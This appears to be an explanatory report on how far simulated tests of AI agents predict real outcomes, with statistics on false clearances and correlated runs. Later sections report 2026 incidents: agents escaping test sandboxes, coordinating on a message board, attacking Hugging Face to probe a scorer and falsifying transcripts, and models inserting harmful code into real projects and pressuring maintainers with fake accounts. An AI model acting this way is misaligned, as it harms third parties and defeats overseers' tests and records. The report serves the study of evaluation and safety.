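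The team repeated the audit at an office and in a second home, both with different equipment. In 200 trials, they found no false clearances for completion, reported state or settled outcome. At both sites, the software waits for the device to confirm a change before updating the reported state. Neither site's camera could time changes of less than a second, so the team drew no conclusions about what a person there would have seen at the shortest delays. The simulators don't model how a home's software detects that a device has changed, which can determine whether a simulated pass holds in practice.

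### Predicting which passes will fail

SimuHome's verdicts were no help in finding the trials that would fail, because it had passed them all. Zhan and colleagues therefore built a risk profile, a table of failure rates from 586 earlier trials. They grouped the results by the property checked, the stage or direction of the action, and the devices involved. If k of the n simulated passes in a group failed in reality, the predicted risk was

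(k + ½) ÷ (n + 1)

Four failures in 20 passes give a forecast risk of 21%. No failures in 20 passes give 2.4%, so a short clean record still gives a forecast above zero.

The team finalized the profile before trying it on a new task, in which a door sensor controlled a lamp. They had tested this task with virtual devices but never with physical ones. The passes they tried to predict came from the home's real software running virtual devices, so this part of the study provides no direct evidence about SimuHome.

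They scored each method by the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the result, counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Prediction method | Three sessions in natural light | Eight sessions with curtains controlling the light |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a 1% risk for every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Use failure rates by task and delay, ignoring the property | 0.162 | 0.200 |
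| Look up how long each device takes for each action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Use the risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The risk profile beat the method that ignores the property in all eleven sessions. This makes sense, since distinguishing between what the software reports and what the camera records should improve a forecast. But the simple lookup beat the profile in seven of the eight controlled sessions. If a lamp always takes the same time to go dark, a tester needs little information beyond that time.

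Zhan and colleagues suspect that the profile works better than the lookup when conditions change. It scored better in natural light, but with only three sessions the difference could be chance. The eleven wins are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the eight controlled sessions all took place on one day and six of them produced the same pattern of passes and failures. All the evidence on prediction comes from 132 trials of one task in one home.

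The lookup may be the more useful result for a developer, who could time each device once with little effort and add the measured delays to the simulator.

### Why a second simulator didn't help

A developer might try to catch one simulator's mistakes by comparing it with another. *S5-HES Agent* (2026) introduces a simulator that people can set up in ordinary language, and reports that its simulated devices behave in line with data from real ones. Zhan and colleagues compared this simulator's verdicts with SimuHome's on 160 lamp trials that they had already measured in the home. The two simulators agreed whenever both could give a verdict.

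If two simulators each missed half of the real failures, and their errors were independent, only a quarter of the failures would be missed by both. Here, each simulator passed every case it could evaluate, so the second caught none of the failures that the first had missed. Neither simulator modeled the delays that caused the failures.

Requiring a pass from both simulators detected no additional failures in observable effects. The false clearance rate fell from 30 in 160 (18.75%) to 21 in 120 (17.5%) only because the second count excluded 40 trials checked after 0.05 seconds, which S5-HES couldn't judge because it works in steps of 0.1 seconds. Agreement between simulators is useful evidence only if they could plausibly be wrong in different ways. This is also a concern with OpenAI's simulated tools, where the tool simulator and its judge used the same model.

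### When the agent chooses its own actions

Zhan and colleagues also replaced the fixed commands with live AI agents. One agent, which planned its actions before carrying them out, showed a similar pattern in 32 physical trials. The camera detected 12 false clearances, the reported state was wrong in 4, and every lamp settled correctly.

Another agent, which chose each step as it went along, did what the scenario intended in 23 of 32 trials. It took a different action in six and none in three. The team had required at least 80% of trials to match, so they didn't calculate a false clearance rate for this agent. That was sensible, because a rate based only on the 23 matching trials would have left out the nine in which the agent behaved unexpectedly.

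In simulated runs, the same step-by-step program matched the scenarios 52% to 88% of the time with one language model and 100% with another. The team changed the model, its provider and the serving software together, so they can't tell which change made the difference. A developer who changes any of these after a paired test should probably repeat the test.

### Adding tool errors to a test

Agents that work through online services face different problems from agents that control lamps. The benchmark *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), earlier titled *When Simulation Lies*, adds 22 kinds of disturbance to 199 simple tasks. Each kind is based on a reported software fault or a published study. In one reported fault, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent's software froze.

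They tested 21 language models:

| Disturbance | Example | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A typing error in the request | Less than 5 percentage points |
| Choice of tools | Another tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Misleading tool information | A wrong tool whose name suggests it is cheap or fast | About 40 points |
| Errors while running | The first attempt times out | About 30 points |

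Larger models weren't reliably better at the last two kinds. Most of the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the falls may be different for today's strongest agents.

These tests can reveal weaknesses that don't appear in a clean simulation, but they don't measure a false clearance rate. The benchmark makes the first tool call fail every time, while live tools usually work. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored 71% on the clean tasks and about 28 points lower with running errors. If such errors affected 2% of live tasks, they would reduce its overall accuracy by only about half a point (0.02 × 28). Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how often the errors occur in live use.

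The scoring also rewards an agent for retrying the right tool after an error and gives it nothing for stopping, so a high score shows persistence, which isn't always safe. Retrying a weather lookup is reasonable, but retrying a payment that went through before the time-out pays twice. When access is refused, which is one of the added errors, asking the user may be safer than retrying.

### A certificate based on simulated passes

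*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a "Trust Certificate" for agents in fields such as banking and healthcare. A program would generate test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules, and a language model would judge the agent's responses. An agent that passed at least 95% of the scenarios could go live. Between 80% and 95%, it would need a person's approval, and below 80% the system would block it.

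The certificate would state what the agent may do and how much freedom it has. It would apply to one version of the agent's code, model and industry description, so a change to any of these would invalidate it. This is a good safeguard against relying on old tests. But the testing system would issue the certificate, so it wouldn't by itself amount to certification by a responsible body.

Tuan and Sanyal mainly tested how well they could generate scenarios. They produced 1,800 and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements in the United States and Vietnam. On average, scenarios from the structured description covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented users. The structured description's advantage over a plain prompt could have been due to chance. Its coverage also fell short of the 95% the proposal calls for, so an agent could pass every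 scenario while more than half of the requirements went untested.

The team also planted 25 faults in agents to see whether the scenarios would expose them. Scenarios from the structured description detected 40% to 56% of the faults, depending on which language model wrote the scenarios. The detection rate matters because an agent can have a high pass rate on tests that miss its faults.

Nobody has checked the certificate against live outcomes. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the 95% and 80% thresholds against real incident rates, and no agent in their pilot reached 95%, so they had no approved agents whose later failures they could count. They describe a bank's screening agent that missed two matches with a sanctions list during a trial run, before simulation exposed a fault in how it handled Vietnamese names. This shows that simulation can find a real fault, but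 it doesn't establish how often an approved agent would fail.

Even a well-calibrated pass rate would not measure how serious each failure was. The evaluation also lacks independence. One language model wrote a third of the scenarios and judged all of them, and one author designed both the industry descriptions and the list of requirements. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

### Simulators that learn from video

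Some developers now test robots and cars in world models, neural networks that learn from recordings to generate what would happen after an action. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that existing procedures for checking simulators, including those for driving toolchains, assume that engineers built the simulator from parts they can validate. They propose five levels of evidence for world models:

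| Level | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated video looks realistic and stays coherent |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results |
| L2 | The reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the simulator refuses other cases |
| L3 | Testers can tell whether the simulator or the agent caused a failure |
| L4 | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality within the stated conditions |

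They tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista and Epona, with 400 clips. Vista produced the more realistic video, but Epona followed driving commands better, carrying out the intended manoeuvre in 54% of clips compared with Vista's 33%. A developer who chose by appearance would have picked the model that responded less well to the car's actions.

Errors also grew with time. Vista's average distance from the commanded path stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2 seconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes three seconds to stop, so Vista's average error would exceed half a lane's width before the car stopped.

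Oefinger and colleagues measured L0, L1 and one part of L2, the time limit. They didn't compare the models' reactions with real physics or reach L4. Zhan and colleagues collected the kind of evidence L4 needs, but for conventional simulators. They say their method could also work for a world model, but they haven't tested this.

L4 calls for a correlation between simulated and real results, which may not be enough for a release decision. Suppose five agents succeed in 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% of simulated runs, and each does 20 points worse in reality. The correlation is perfect, yet a developer who required 90% in simulation would release two agents with real success rates of 75% and 70%. Measuring the false clearance rate would reveal this problem.

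## AI agent tests that reached real systems in 2026

An agent that can break into computers could do real harm during a test, so developers test it in a closed environment, on copies of real software. This is safe only if the agent can't affect anything outside that environment. The test statistics also assume that the runs don't affect one another. In July 2026, both assumptions failed in the same test at OpenAI.

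### The July test at OpenAI

The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to know the full extent of its models' abilities.

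According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, which agents used as a message board and to reach the internet. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws. A sandbox that contains one generation of models may not contain the next, so validation has to be repeated as models improve.

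The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few percent of them took part in the attack.

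Like Knight Capital, OpenAI had warnings. In late May, during training, one of its teams noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity made the shared service fail. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, but the managers handling the problem didn't know about the message board. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

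### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and METR found that some tasks were impossible by mistake. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The faulty tasks gave persistent agents a reason to look for a way around the test, whereas faulty test questions usually only waste effort.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

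METR's explanation better fits the fact that the agents already had the answers, but OpenAI still lists searching for solutions online as a primary cause. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Under either explanation, the agents had stopped trying to solve the task and were trying to defeat the test.

METR found that agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Even the claim that an agent behaved well in a particular set of runs depends on an accurate record of those runs.

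### What connected runs are worth

Let c be the average correlation between the results of two runs. It is 0 if one result tells you nothing about the other and 1 if they always match. If a single run has variance σ², the average of n runs has variance

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)c)

An average of m independent runs has variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent runs that n correlated runs are worth:

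m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c)

The correlations in this table are invented, because nobody has published a measured one for the OpenAI test.

| Average correlation (invented) | 1,200 runs are worth | 12,000 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| 0.001 | 546 | 923 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, 1,200 clean runs would put the failure rate below about 3.3% by the 3/n rule, instead of 0.25%. Extra runs soon stop helping, because the total can never exceed 1/c. (Using the 3/n rule this way is only approximate, since the formula describes the precision of an average and not the chance of seeing no failures.)

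A message board can produce a much higher correlation. Suppose a developer tests agents in batches of 1,200. In one batch out of 100, a board forms and 700 agents attack, and in the other 99 nobody does. The average attack rate is

0.01 × 700 ÷ 1,200 = 0.58%

The correlation between runs in a batch is about 0.58 in this example, so a batch of 1,200 runs gives less evidence than two independent runs. A developer who ran one batch would probably see 1,200 clean runs and conclude, without enough evidence, that the rate was below 0.25%. To find out how often boards form, the developer would have to count batches, and would need about 60 clean batches to put the chance of a board forming in a batch below 5%.

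Interaction also changes what the agents can do. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and that some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own task to help the others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Adjusting the sample size can't correct for this change, because a test of isolated agents doesn't measure what a group can do. If agents could interact in live use, developers also need to test them in groups, in an environment that is actually closed.

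### Other tests that reached real people

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mistake that left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

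The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so they shouldn't count as 19 separate failures.

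AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, programs that block harmful hacking. For these reasons, the software developer Simon Willison found the result entirely unsurprising. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the agents' behaviour but was still surprised by it. Internet access doesn't explain why the agents decided to deceive the real people it allowed them to reach.

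In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. It described the people involved as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from just before the attack, using a simulated internet. They edited the model's notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, even though it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

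Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. As in the pricing experiments, asking a model about its behaviour cannot replace testing it. The researchers also recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real, because a model can wrongly say the same about real people.

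### A simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI later recreated this kind of situation without any real targets. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios based on the recent incidents and ran each one five times. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that the intended target uses. A language model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated everything outside the agent, as in AISI's other test of Astra.

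Astra tried to deliver harmful code to a project outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. Astra's rate depends heavily on the set-up, and was 12% in the other test.

The comparison with Sol is more reliable. If all five runs of a scenario always gave the same result, the 500 runs would provide only as much information as 100 independent runs. Even then, the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% would be more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The scenarios may not be fully independent either, because one automated process wrote them all.

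The true rates in these scenarios could be higher, because some runs ended before the model had finished its attack. Souly and colleagues consider the main limitation to be that Astra may have attacked more readily because it suspected a simulation, in which case the rates could be lower in a real environment.

Astra's simulated supervisor was unrealistic. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated message, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs. A human supervisor would probably have refused, but the message is standard for agents that work unattended, so the test may be fairly realistic for them.

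Clearer instructions again helped a lot. In the same ten scenarios, adding a sentence that limited the scope to what was listed cut attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

### Using the result in a release decision

AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model itself would attempt. The rate of successful attacks in live use depends on two further quantities:

live rate = share of tasks that present such a situation × share of those in which the model attacks × share of attacks that the safeguards miss

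AISI measured only how often the agent attacked when the test situation arose, which was 29.2% of the time. Suppose one task in 10,000 presents such a situation and the safeguards miss one attack in 100. Attacks would then get past the safeguards in about three in ten million tasks (0.0001 × 0.292 × 0.01). If the safeguards missed one attack in five, the rate would be about six in a million. The 29.2% is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether the released product is safe enough.

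Simulation can show how effective safeguards need to be. Astra attacked about 4.6 times as often as Sol. If safeguards that miss one attack in 100 are good enough for Sol, Astra's would have to miss no more than about one in 460 to keep the rate of missed attacks in live use the same, assuming both models meet such situations equally often.

The multiplication also requires a miss rate measured on attacks like these. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model that wrongly justifies its actions can mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning. Safeguards that catch 99% of ordinary attacks might therefore catch a much smaller share of these. A release decision needs a second test in the same scenarios with the safeguards on.

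When OpenAI studied its own incident, it found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. However, OpenAI measured this drop after it knew which behaviour to look for.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the system card published with the model described the simulated attacks, but the launch announcement didn't. Six days later, OpenAI added a warning to the card that finding no failures in its own alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

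### Changes to testing by December 2026

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its test environments. By late August, it had announced several changes:

- It is building more isolated sandboxes and adding network controls, so that one compromised service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet.
- It requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
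- Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- It is training models to report broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so a different kind of escape might be harder to detect. Training models to stop also helps, because it reduces the number of agents that try to escape.

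AISI also strengthened its sandboxes and began monitoring agents during tests. In December, it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and said it had run every test without internet access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any run.

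Another configuration mistake in this test let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers at the network's edge, although it didn't expose anyone outside. The results therefore show what the models can do from inside the network, but not whether they could have got in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the simulation had no security staff, real users or cloud services, and that AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

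TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI had expected to use Zero Energy for several months. The pass rate can no longer show whether a later model is more capable, though the run time still might. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.
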